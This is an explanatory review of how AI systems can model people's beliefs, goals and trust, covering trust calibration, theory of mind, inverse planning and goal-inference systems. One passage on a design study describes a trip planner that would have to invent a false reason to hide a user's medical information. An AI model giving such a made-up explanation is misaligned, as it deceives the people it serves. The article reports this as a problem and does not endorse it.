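# How AI systems should model human beliefs and goals to earn and convey trust

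## What trust, reliance and theory of mind mean

People now work alongside AI systems that give them advice, act for them or share a physical task with them. Such a system can keep a model of the person it works with, meaning whatever it stores or computes about what that person believes, wants and expects, and how much they trust it. Researchers in several fields propose using these models to bring people's trust into line with what the systems can do. The proposal joins two lines of research that began separately, one on why people trust or distrust machines and the other on theory of mind. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use these to predict what they will do.

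*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes people clearing bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table with a robot arm. The arm could handle every object, but inexperienced participants stopped it when it reached for the wine glass because they feared it would break the glass. Chen and colleagues then simulated planning for an arm that fails on the glass nine times in ten. A person should stop that arm, but someone who trusts it too much will let it break the glass. In both cases, the person acts sensibly on a mistaken belief about the arm. An arm that doesn't estimate that belief will reach for the glass the same way with either person.

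### Trust and reliance

Most research on trust in machines starts from a definition in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which reviewed work from psychology, sociology and engineering. The paper defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Under this definition, trust is always relative to something the person is trying to do, and it does not apply when the person does not depend on the agent for anything.

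Lee and See chose the word "attitude" carefully because the literature they reviewed used "trust" for several different things: an expectation, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and even the state of being vulnerable. They sorted these out with a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this scheme, trust is an attitude, and reliance is the behaviour of accepting the system's advice or letting it act. The definition of trust is still not quite settled. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes it as a willingness to be vulnerable, though it distinguishes trust from reliance just as firmly.

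How much people rely on a system often doesn't match how much they trust it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. People also rely on a system to save effort or because their job requires it. Lee and See report that operators tend to take manual control when their confidence in themselves exceeds their trust in the machine, and to rely on the machine when the reverse is true. This makes it hard for a system to estimate trust by watching what people do, because a person who overrides it may distrust it or may simply be good at the job.

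### Calibrated trust, over-reliance and under-reliance

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See plot a person's trust against the system's capability, with calibrated trust on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below. As an example of overtrust, they cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. For distrust, they cite paper mills, where some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the possible benefit.

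Trust can match capability on average but not in detail, so Lee and See add two more measures. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. If a system gets much worse and the person's trust barely changes, resolution is low. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. Someone who would let the robot arm take the bottles but not the glass has trust with high functional specificity. People seem capable of this: in experiments Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower people's trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

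Over-reliance and under-reliance are the corresponding errors in behaviour. Researchers measure over-reliance as the share of the system's wrong answers that people follow, and under-reliance as the share of its right answers that people reject. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, have people decide alone, look at the AI's answer and then decide again. They count only the cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, which leaves out mistakes the person would have made anyway. Suppose a doctor at first disagrees with the system on 50 patients, and the system is wrong about 20 of them and right about 30. If the doctor switches to the system's diagnosis for 5 of the 20 and keeps their own for 12 of the 30, over-reliance is 25% and under-reliance is 40%.

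Srinivasan and Thomason's results show why trust is worth tracking. They asked doctors to rate their trust in a diagnostic assistant after every case. When doctors' trust was high, they went on to accept 26% of the assistant's misdiagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The two rates measure different things, and overall accuracy cannot replace either of them. A person who accepts everything from an adviser that is right nine times in ten will also be right nine times in ten, but will have an over-reliance rate of 100%. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and argue that trust questionnaires do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately, which would require them to tell its correct advice from its incorrect advice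 and act on the difference. A person might know that a system errs in 30% of cases, and so have well-calibrated trust, without being able to tell which cases those are.

Calibrating trust sometimes helps little. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research needs written largely with military teams in mind, points to conflicting experimental results and concludes that calibrated trust alone is not enough to improve performance. If the person and the machine tend to fail on the same cases, knowing when to doubt the machine does not help, because the person has no better answer. It may even make sense to rely on a machine that does a task worse than the person would, if that frees the person for something more important. Calibrated trust is a reasonable design target, but its purpose is to improve decisions, so evaluations need to assess those decisions too.

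### Theory of mind

The term "theory of mind" comes from research on apes. Premack and Woodruff (1978) wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because no one can observe mental states directly and because attributing them yields predictions about behaviour. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, short films of a man trying to reach bananas that were hanging too high, lying outside his cage or blocked by a box. They then offered her pairs of photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came on the same problem, in which the man had to unload heavy cement blocks from the box before he could move it.

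Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah had recognised what the man wanted and knew, but they acknowledged that this experiment could not prove it. Sarah might have been completing a familiar sequence of actions, or picking what she would have done in the man's place. The same doubt applies to machines, which can also make the right prediction without considering anyone's beliefs.

A false-belief test helps show whether a child is reasoning about another person's mind or only about the facts. In the standard version, which Leslie (2000) describes, Sally puts a marble in a basket, covers it and leaves. While she is away, Ann moves the marble to a box. A child who has watched this is asked where Sally will look when she returns. To answer correctly that she will look in the basket, the child has to understand that Sally wants the marble and believes it is still there. Bloom and German (2000) explain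 that if Sally's belief were true, the child could answer from the marble's location without thinking about her mind. Most children pass at around four. Bloom and German add that the task is also hard for other reasons, such as having to follow two characters at once, so a child who fails may still understand that beliefs can be false.

To pass the test, an AI system needs to record where the marble is separately from where Sally thinks it is, and it must predict her behaviour from her belief. In the wine glass case, it needs to record the arm's actual success rate separately from the person's opinion of it.

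That opinion is a belief about the system. A first-order model covers what the person believes and wants regarding the world, such as where the glass is and whether it should go on the tray. A second-order model covers what the person believes about the system itself, including what it can do, what it knows and what it is trying to achieve, and trust depends heavily on these beliefs. (Psychologists use "second-order" more narrowly, for beliefs about beliefs, as in Premack and Woodruff's example "Mary knows that John thinks he will win". They observed that people grow uncomfortable after about four such steps.) *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (2022) builds its framework on this distinction, separating the AI agent's model of the human from the model that the human ascribes to the agent. In the planning work it extends, the agent uses its estimate of the latter when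 choosing what to do.

People also model machines. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026), crediting Wang and Goel, describes mutual theory of mind as the case in which each side holds a theory of the other's mind and revises it from the other's feedback. Words like "theory" and "mind" can overstate what AI systems do. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) objects that these systems only build statistical models of what people do, without genuinely understanding mental states, and that good collaboration may not need more than this. This is a fair warning about vocabulary, but it matters less for the design proposal, which needs the system's estimates to be accurate and to affect what it does, whether or not the system understands mental states.

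### The proposal as a chain

Together, these ideas describe a system that first infers what a person believes and wants, then uses that to predict what the person will do, and finally chooses its actions and words so that the person's trust matches its real ability. *Operationalizing Theories of Theory of Mind* (Gurney, Marsella and colleagues, 2021) lists nearly the same parts as minimum requirements for an AI helper: it must be able to infer beliefs from observations, predict behaviour from those beliefs, and handle beliefs about beliefs.

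With the capable arm, the system would infer that the person wants the glass intact and expects the arm to drop it. It would predict that the person will intervene if it reaches for the glass now. So it might move the plastic bottles first, where a failure would do no harm, and let the person watch it succeed. With the unreliable arm, the system would infer that the person expects success and predict that they will sit still, so it should warn them or leave the glass to them. Chen and colleagues say the robot should monitor trust and influence it until it matches the robot's capabilities. Lee and See had already advised designers to design for "appropriate trust not greater trust". A system built only to raise trust would not help the person with the unreliable arm, or would make their mistake more likely.

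A success rate printed on the arm would treat the two people at the table alike, although they need opposite corrections. Modelling each person's beliefs allows for different corrections, but any step in the inference can go wrong. Someone who stops the arm may distrust it or may just like to carry their own glassware, and a system that guesses wrong will try to correct a belief the person never had. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) concludes, with suitable caution, that modelling other minds has the potential to improve trust in agents.

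### Earning trust and conveying it

A system earns trust by reliably serving the person's goals, and conveys trust by letting the person see when it is reliable and when it is not. The capable arm did only the first. Lee and See make this distinction between "trustworthy" automation, which performs efficiently and reliably, and "trustable" automation, which helps people form well-calibrated trust.

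Lee and See cite a survey of more than 1,400 people in which the credibility of websites depended heavily on things like response speed, a listed street address and photographs of the organisation, which are weak evidence that the content is correct. They argue that trust is better based on what the system has done so far, how it works and what its designers built it for, and they recommend showing people all three. They also note that the most reliable algorithms are sometimes the hardest to understand, so a simpler but less reliable system may give better results when a person has to work with it.

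Modeling a person's goals and beliefs matters for both earning and conveying trust. Reliability counts only relative to someone's goals. A robot arm that clears a table flawlessly has not earned the trust of a person who wanted the glass left where it was. What is useful to show a person when conveying trust depends on what they already believe. The National Academies' review makes this point about explanations, noting that when people ordinarily explain things to each other, they have to start from what they think the listener believes.

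### Where the proposal came from

Trust has the longer history in engineering. Thomas Sheridan, a pioneer of human factors (the study of how people work with machines), argued in the 1970s that trust might govern people's dealings with automation as it does their dealings with each other. Experiments by Bonnie Muir, John Lee and Neville Moray from the late 1980s onward showed that researchers could measure such trust consistently. The US defence research agency DARPA later included trust in the aims of its explainable AI programme. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) quotes one of these aims, that users should "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their AI partners.

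Roboticists and planning researchers have studied how to build theory of mind into machines. In 2002 Brian Scassellati gave humanoid robots models of basic perceptual skills, such as following a person's gaze, as a step towards theory of mind. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) argued that taking people's mental models into account changes almost every part of an agent's design, from estimating the state of the world to choosing what to do next. Cognitive scientists built simulations of human reasoning. In PsychSim, the platform that Gurney and colleagues use, every simulated agent has a model of itself and of the others.

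Defence research on human-machine teams brought these ideas together. In *Cognitive Models as a Computational Correlate of Theory of Mind*, Blaha, of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, observed that researchers who wanted transparent automation, explainable AI and real-time monitoring of operators had been "implicitly demanding a theory of mind". Blaha argued that recognising patterns in a teammate's actions would not be enough, because a machine needs some representation of people's beliefs and goals to anticipate what they will do. The paper left open the question of when requiring the machine to have a full theory of mind would put the team at a disadvantage. The Air Force has since funded Arizona State University's *Building and Exploiting Theory of Mind to Support Trust Calibration* with a $450,000 grant running from August 2023 to July 2026.

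## Deciding what to represent about a person

Someone clearing a table with a robot arm has many beliefs and wishes, and most of them make no difference to what the arm should do. Designers have to choose which of these the system will represent, and in what form. They usually make this choice before the system infers anything, because it can only estimate what its model of the person includes.

### Which mental states inform which decisions

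*Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) takes seven kinds of mental state from a review of theory-of-mind tests for young children: intentions, beliefs, desires, emotions, knowledge, perspectives and the understanding of non-literal meanings such as sarcasm. A designer also needs to know how each one would change what a system does. The table below groups the main candidates by the decisions they inform.

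| What to represent | Example | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about the world | Someone thinks the glass is already on the tray | Whether to tell them otherwise |
| Goals | A pedestrian at the kerb is waiting for a lift and does not want to cross | Which outcome to work towards |
| Knowledge and skill | A cook does not know the next step of a recipe | How much to help or explain |
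| Momentary states | One of three friends goes quiet when the others agree to a trip | Whether to act now, wait or ask |
| Beliefs about the system | Someone expects the robot arm to drop the glass | Whether to demonstrate, warn or hand over |

*A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* describes the same link between models and decisions more formally. In its framework, an agent chooses its actions mainly using its own model of the task and predicts the other agent's actions mainly using its beliefs about that agent.

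The children's list has no separate entry for beliefs about the system, but these beliefs came up when Wang and colleagues asked people who build AI products to imagine a trip planner for three friends. One pair of participants noted that two of the friends, Jack and Amy, might accept the assistant's plan because they know little about AI. A planner that didn't represent this possibility would treat their agreement as a sign that they like the plan.

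The candidates also differ in how long they last. A cook's skill changes over months, while a pause at the stove lasts seconds. In another of the study's scenarios, Jaime hesitates while cooking for his partner. His partner is about to help him when a robot reaches between them and takes the spatula. The robot detects the pause correctly, but to respond well it also needs some estimate of what the couple wants from the evening.

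### Four forms of representation

A system can list possible mental states and give each one a probability, such as 0.7 that the person expects the arm to drop the glass and 0.3 that they just like to carry it themselves. This lets the system represent uncertainty and keep a person's false beliefs separate from the facts. But the computation grows quickly because the possibilities multiply. Three mental states with ten possible values each make 1,000 combinations, and Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, requires a sum over all of them. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) gives this as one reason such models have been hard to use in live systems.

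*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sum over hypotheses small by having a language model propose a few for each situation and then discarding the unlikely ones. Without the discarding step, the system was about as accurate but processed 53% more text. A person can read a list of hypotheses and object to one, but the true explanation may be missing from the list, and few people could say whether a probability of 0.7 should have been 0.5.

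Researchers often represent trust as a single number, which takes almost no memory or computation to store and update. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* similarly uses one number between 0 and 1 for an agent's whole capacity to reason about others. But a single trust score doesn't show which tasks the trust applies to. A score of 0.6 could describe someone who half-trusts the arm with everything, or someone who trusts it fully with bottles and not at all with the wine glass. A system can easily show the person their score and let them move it up or down, but they cannot use it to say that they distrust the arm only with the glass.

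Written profiles can hold that kind of detail. The system in *RALI@iKAT 2026* (2026) prompts a language model after each conversation turn for new lasting facts about the user. Its instructions allow only what the user stated or clearly implied, exclude the assistant's inferences, and require a corrected fact when the user revises an old one. *From Passive Retrieval to Active Memory Navigation* (2026) limits its profile to 2,000 characters and instructs the model to omit a field rather than speculate. Such rules keep a profile short and checkable, but they exclude most of what a system would need to respond to hesitation or misplaced trust, since people rarely state these outright.

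Anyone can read a written profile, but editing it may not correct the system's behaviour. In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) tested a recommender that predicts a person's film ratings from a written summary of their tastes. They rewrote a profile to describe a fan of crime thrillers instead of romantic comedies, then had the system rescore 330 titles. Predicted ratings rose by about 0.07 points on a five-point scale in every genre, and the share of crime titles in the top 50 went from 28% to 30%. The system had been trained on titles that people chose themselves, and to predict ratings accurately rather than to rank titles well. As a result, it used the profile to estimate how generously the person rated films, and hardly at all to estimate what they liked. The researchers suggest training on rankings and including titles the person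 did not choose.

People often can't see the whole profile that a commercial assistant keeps about them. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) audited five assistants. The memory pages of ChatGPT, Claude and Replika displayed between 25% and 40% of the personal attributes tested, and those of Gemini and Copilot displayed none. Questions about one attribute at a time revealed more. People also seldom request the entries. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found no explicit request behind 96% of 2,050 ChatGPT memories, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found much the same in a sample of 7,051 updates, although OpenAI's help page told users "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". Hidden entries pose privacy risks, and people are unlikely to correct entries they don't know about.

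A language model also forms estimates of its user, even if no one designed a component to hold them. They are in its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a conversation. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) extracted an open-source chatbot's estimates of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from its activations, and built a dashboard that let people see and change them. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, compressed such estimates into 128 numbers covering 13 attributes, including how much the user trusts AI. They could read the attributes from these numbers almost as well as from the full activations.

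Changing the estimates was less precise. When Holmov and colleagues pushed Llama-3.1-8B's estimate of one attribute towards a different value, its answers about that attribute flipped 78% of the time, compared with 21% for an older method. But its answers about the other twelve attributes also flipped 37% of the time. Someone who corrected their gender on a dashboard built this way might also change the system's estimate of their income.

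A model's activations can hold far more about a person than a designer would think to list. The model computes them anyway, so the extra work is in reading them, which takes access to the model's internals and further training. Researchers at Anthropic, writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. The descriptions revealed traits such as the user's gender. However, the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so a reader can't be sure that a description accurately reports what the model has inferred.

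A system can combine a written profile with probabilities. The profile suits stable facts and stated goals, which the person can check. Probabilities suit guesses about what the person currently believes or intends, and the system should be ready to drop those guesses.

### What practitioners would build

Wang and colleagues ran 13 two-hour design sessions with 26 US practitioners, pairing someone from engineering with someone from design each time. Each pair chose one of six scenarios in which an AI system misreads people, listed what the people might be thinking, and drew a storyboard of a system that does better. Besides the trip planner and the cooking robot, the scenarios included:

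- a family assistant that hears a mother shout "This is why we can't have nice things" and cancels the china her husband had ordered for her birthday
- a smart home that greets an exhausted woman with bright lights and an energetic playlist
- a self-driving car that brakes hard for a pedestrian who isn't crossing
- a companion chatbot that takes a sarcastic "Kill me now" literally and calls the emergency services

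The researchers drew three recommendations from the sessions. One was that a system's reading of people should be situated, meaning that it takes account of the social setting. The storyboards typically combined two to five sources of data, such as facial expressions, heart rate and the state of the room. The practitioners also wanted the technology to be unobtrusive, and one pair shrank the cooking robot to a small tablet. These aims conflict, because a system that senses more is harder to make unobtrusive. Another pair had the trip planner infer from medical information why the third friend, Lily, was reluctant, and then realised that the planner could not explain its new plan to the group without revealing her reason. It would have to invent a different one, which the pair recognised as another trust problem.

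The system should also follow mental states as they change. One pair gave the family assistant a timer so that it would check on the mother again once she had calmed down. But following people over time means monitoring them, and one engineer asked, "do the people want to be seen?" Such monitoring conflicts with people's control over what the system collects.

Finally, the system should be subjective, meaning fitted to the individual. One person shouts when angry and another goes quiet, so volume alone is a poor sign of anger. Fitting a system to each person is in tension with how companies build AI products, which have to work for very large numbers of people. Several pairs dealt with the uncertainty by having the system suggest or ask instead of acting, so that a wrong guess would do little damage.

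Nobody built or tested these designs, and the researchers told participants to ignore real-world constraints when drawing them. The study is therefore better evidence of the trade-offs experienced developers expect than of what users would accept. Wang and colleagues themselves favour modest systems that pick up a cue, make a small adjustment and learn from the response, such as a phone that detects its owner shaking it repeatedly and asks whether they need help. They prefer this approach partly because they share some of the doubts of critics who question whether people understand each other by inferring mental states.

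### When a model of the person is worth its cost

Modelling someone's mind takes computation and data, and sometimes it brings no benefit. In DARPA's ASIST programme, researchers built AI coaches with some theory of mind to advise search and rescue teams. As *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* recounts, teams could do the experimental tasks well without much social interaction, so this ability was largely redundant, although the coaches still made useful contributions. The paper also cites work on negotiation in which reasoning about what others think you think helped in unpredictable settings and did harm in simple ones. It concludes that a system should model minds only under certain conditions, and proposes a test for them:

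λ₁ · IA + λ₂ · (1 − AT) + λ₃ · |RS − 1| > θ

IA is information asymmetry, or how much the system and the other agent know different things. AT is how readily the system can work out its best move without considering the other agent's mind. RS is the system's reasoning ability divided by its estimate of the other agent's, so the third term grows when the two abilities seem badly mismatched. The λs are weights. If the total exceeds the threshold θ, the system models the other agent's mind. It then decides whether to accept the result, and is more likely to accept it when the other agent's signals are strong and the situation is simple.

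In the wine glass example, the robot arm has data on its success rate that the person lacks, so the information asymmetry is high. The best order for clearing the table also depends on whether the person will intervene, which the arm can't predict from the task alone. Both are reasons to model the person. If the person leaves the room, the arm can plan from its success rate and the positions of the objects alone.

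The test does not yet have values for its weights or threshold, covers only a single encounter between two agents in conflict, and has yet to be validated in simulations. The paper calls information asymmetry a necessary condition, but the formula only adds it to the other terms, so a system could start modelling someone who knows exactly what the system knows. The paper acknowledges this and leaves the choice to later experiments. The test is also partly circular, because estimating how well the other side reasons already requires some mind modelling. In the paper, an agent makes this estimate with little computation by starting from its own ability and adjusting, but a machine's own ability may be a poor guide to a person's.

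Experiments give firmer support to a narrower kind of selectivity. Zhang and colleagues start with the fewest mental variables that could answer a question and add another only if it reduces uncertainty by more than a set penalty. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. In one test story, a florist called Kavya starts arranging roses, unaware that a monkey has damaged them. A model of only her observations and beliefs gives a 0.5 probability that she thinks the roses are fresh, which is an entropy of 0.693. The system then adds her actions and her goal, because someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would not start arranging roses she thought were ruined. If that raised the probability to 0.9, entropy would fall to about 0.33, a reduction far larger than the penalty of a few hundredths for extra variables.

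Leaving out some variables and past steps also improved some of their results. A version that always used the same full set of variables needed much more computation and did poorly on problems that set did not fit. Another version considered every past step of each story and was less accurate than the selective one, because irrelevant events interfered with its inferences.

People are selective too. In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) had players choose between watching another agent and exploring for themselves. Their choices closely matched a model that weighs what the other agent's likely goal would reveal against the value of exploring alone. In one case from *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), the player was close to two wizards, one of whom had an amulet, and the other agent was far from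 both. Most participants chose not to watch the other agent. According to *The division of labor in communication* (2018), the effort worth spending on taking someone's perspective depends on how much effort they are likely to make in return. By the same reasoning, a system needs to guess less about a person who readily speaks up.

*Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (2014) gives a mathematical basis for deciding what to leave out. Its method groups all models of another agent that predict the same behaviour, keeps one from each group and gives it the group's total probability. The best plan stays the same and usually takes much less computation to find. Models belong in the same group only if their predictions match over the whole interaction. A person who is afraid the wine glass will break and a person who likes carrying their own glassware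 will both stop the arm today. After watching it move several glasses safely, only the first is likely to let it continue, so the system should model them separately.

As a rule of thumb, designers can leave out a mental state if the system would act the same way, now and later, whatever that state was. The smart home needs to represent whether the woman at the door wants a quiet evening or a productive one, but not whether she is tired or sad if it would dim the lights either way. If it can't infer which kind of evening she wants, it can leave the music off and ask her.

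## Inferring beliefs and goals from what a person does

A system cannot observe a person's beliefs and goals, so it has to estimate them from evidence such as the person's movements. When people plan, they start from a goal and work out what to do. Inverse planning works backwards from what a person did to the beliefs and goals that would make it sensible. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum developed the idea in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) to explain how people infer each other's goals. They later extended it to beliefs and desires together, and engineers have since built it into machines.

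### The method step by step

The system first lists hypotheses, each of which pairs something the person might believe with something they might want. It gives every pair a probability based on what it knew beforehand. Then it works out, for each pair, how likely the person would have been to act as they did if that pair were the true one. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(belief, goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | belief, goal) × P(belief, goal)

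The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The system multiplies the two terms on the right for every pair, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The first of those terms depends on an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is that they act roughly sensibly, which means they tend to pick the action that looks best to them but don't do so every time. The softmax rule, also known as Boltzmann or noisy rationality, expresses this as:

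P(action | belief, goal) = exp(β × U(action)) / Σ exp(β × U(each available action))

U is how good an action looks to someone with that belief and goal, which may differ from how good it really is. β is how reliably the person picks the action that looks best. They choose at random when β = 0 and almost always pick the best-looking action when β is large. With two options, they pick the better-looking one 90% of the time when β times the difference in U is about 2.2.

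### A worked example

Suppose a person leaves a ball on the left side of a room and a doll on the right, and someone swaps the toys while the person is out. The person comes back and walks to the left side, where the doll now is. A system that saw the swap has to work out which toy the person wants. Researchers have used a similar task with a robot.

We assume that the person is equally likely to want either toy, and that there is an 80% chance they still think the ball is on the left. We also assume that 90% of the time, people head for the place where they believe the toy they want is.

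| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of going left | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the ball, thinks it is on the left | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 72% |
| Wants the ball, knows it is on the right | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 2% |
| Wants the doll, thinks it is on the right | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 8% |
| Wants the doll, knows it is on the left | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 18% |

The products add up to 0.50, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The two rows in which the person wants the ball add up to 74%. A system that assumed the person knew about the swap would give only a 10% probability to their wanting the ball, because someone who wanted the ball and knew where it was would go left only one time in ten. The system would be confident that the person wanted the doll and might tidy the ball away.

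The step to the left changes the system's estimate of what the person wants, but not of what they believe. The chance that they are mistaken about the toys is still 80%, because going left fits a mistaken person who wants the ball just as well as an informed person who wants the doll. If the person also says "I'm getting the ball", the chance that they are mistaken rises to 97% (0.36 out of 0.37), and the system has good reason to tell them that the ball has moved.

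Seeing the same move again adds little. If the person kept setting off to the left without finding out about the swap, the estimated probability that they want the ball would level off at 80%, because an informed person who wants the doll would also go left, and there was a one in five chance from the start that the person was informed.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning is a closely related method in machine learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to collect as much reward as possible, and a reward function specifies how much each outcome is worth. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from someone's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for this in 2000.

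The inferred rewards need to match what a person really wants if a system is trying to learn that person's goals, but not if it is only imitating an expert, which is how some researchers use the method. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, describe three common assumptions about how people choose: that they always act optimally, that they follow the softmax rule, or that they follow maximal causal entropy, seeking reward while keeping their choices as varied as they can.

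Inferring a goal can be seen as inverse reinforcement learning done live, from a single episode (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024, *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*). Researchers more often apply inverse reinforcement learning afterwards, to a collection of expert demonstrations. Its standard versions assume that the person knows how the world works, and this assumption produced the 10% in the toy example.

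### Combining instructions with actions

Many instructions are ambiguous to a listener who doesn't know what the speaker is doing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built an assistant called CLIPS that interprets words and actions together. In one test, a person and a robot move around a grid of locked doors and coloured keys, and the person is trying to reach one of four gems. In one problem, the person asks for a red key when there are three. CLIPS infers that the person is probably heading for the yellow gem and picks up the red key they need to reach it.

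CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for both partners, follows their own part of it according to the softmax rule, and sometimes mentions a few of its steps aloud. It computes these plans for every gem. A language model then estimates how likely the person would be to use their exact words to ask for those steps. CLIPS multiplies this probability by the probability of the person's actions, so it can apply Bayes' rule once to the words and actions together.

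The assistant must not count its own behaviour as evidence of what the person wants. The person's imagined plan includes actions for the robot, so if the robot has stood still so far, that fits best with a plan that doesn't need it. The robot could then conclude that the person wants a gem they can reach alone, and keep standing still. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this by updating only on what the person does and says.

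Across 30 problems in the grid, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74. A version that used only the person's words gave it 0.55, and one that used only their actions gave it 0.31. In 25 problems set in a simulated household, the figures were 0.63, 0.37 and 0.25. The 100 people who were shown the grid problems gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67, and CLIPS's goal estimates correlated with theirs at 0.93. But the problems deliberately included vague and incomplete instructions, so the advantage over words alone may be smaller for everyday requests. CLIPS also checked every possible goal, which is practical only when there are few of them.

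Later systems use language models to reduce this work. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to predict what the person would do under each goal and then rate how well the predictions fit what they did. These ratings replace the softmax rule, so the system doesn't need to solve a planning problem for every goal. In the experiment, five graduate students each built a structure with a robot arm, and the student and the robot each knew only how the structure should look from their own side. They needed 5.2 steps on average when the robot inferred the student's goal and 6.4 when it did not. The students' average trust score rose from 68.6 beforehand to 84.9 with goal inference and 81.1 without it. With five participants and only four candidate goals, these differences are only suggestive.

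In many everyday tasks, nobody can list the possible goals in advance. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents BALI, a cooking assistant that works without a fixed list. A language model proposes dishes that fit the person's stated wishes and their steps so far, scores them, and revises the list as the person continues. In 967 simulated sessions, BALI's top guess was right 57.5% of the time, hardly better than the 56.7% of an earlier system that used only dialogue. But the right dish was among BALI's top three guesses 98% of the time, compared with 90% for the earlier system, and BALI made 4.9 mistakes per session, compared with 13.4. Because similar dishes share many steps, the robot could help more even when it was unsure of the exact dish.

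### The same behaviour fits different goals

All these systems start from an assumption about how people turn goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot reveal both a person's goals and how the person turns them into actions. They describe a person as a reward function, which is what the person wants, combined with a planner, which is the process that turns wants into actions, biases included. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, and any reward function can explain that behaviour if paired with a suitable planner.

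In the toy example, the system assumed that people head for the toy they want 90% of the time. If it assumed instead that they head away from it 90% of the time, the same step to the left would lead it to estimate a 26% probability that the person wants the ball. The system cannot tell from the person's movements which assumption is right, because someone who wants the doll but heads away from it moves exactly like someone who wants the ball and heads for it.

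This sounds absurd, and a natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. By this measure, one of the simplest explanations is that the person wants nothing and just follows a fixed set of habits. Another is that they want, at every moment, to do exactly what they are doing. And reversing both the planner and the reward function of any explanation makes it barely longer. The explanation most people would accept, with recognisable goals and particular biases, is probably longer than the two simple ones because it has to specify how strong each bias is. (Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last point but do not prove it.)

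Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and think, judging by her cards, that she will win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him with a big win, and think, judging by his confidence, that she will lose. Her call is sensible under either explanation, even though the goals are opposite. Watching how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards could help tell the two explanations apart. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but they point out that anyone who interprets her play is already assuming a great deal about how people work.

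People often agree about each other's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and they suggest giving machines similar assumptions. Their result is therefore not a reason to stop inferring goals, but it does mean that accurate predictions are not enough to confirm that a system has understood them, because it could predict everything a person does and still be wrong about what they want.

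### When the model of human choice is wrong

The softmax rule treats people's mistakes as random, but many are systematic. *Human irrationality*, a 2021 study of simulated people with various biases, gives the example of a person who plans only a few steps ahead and settles for a small reward nearby because they cannot see a larger one further off. A system using the softmax rule would infer that they value the two rewards about equally. The study found that wrongly assuming softmax choice did much more damage than the biases themselves. When the system knew which bias a person had, the bias sometimes made their goals easier to infer.

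The softmax rule is still safer than assuming that people never make mistakes, as *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) showed mathematically. A system that assumes perfect choice gives zero probability to any goal that would make the person's action a mistake, and no later evidence can raise that probability.

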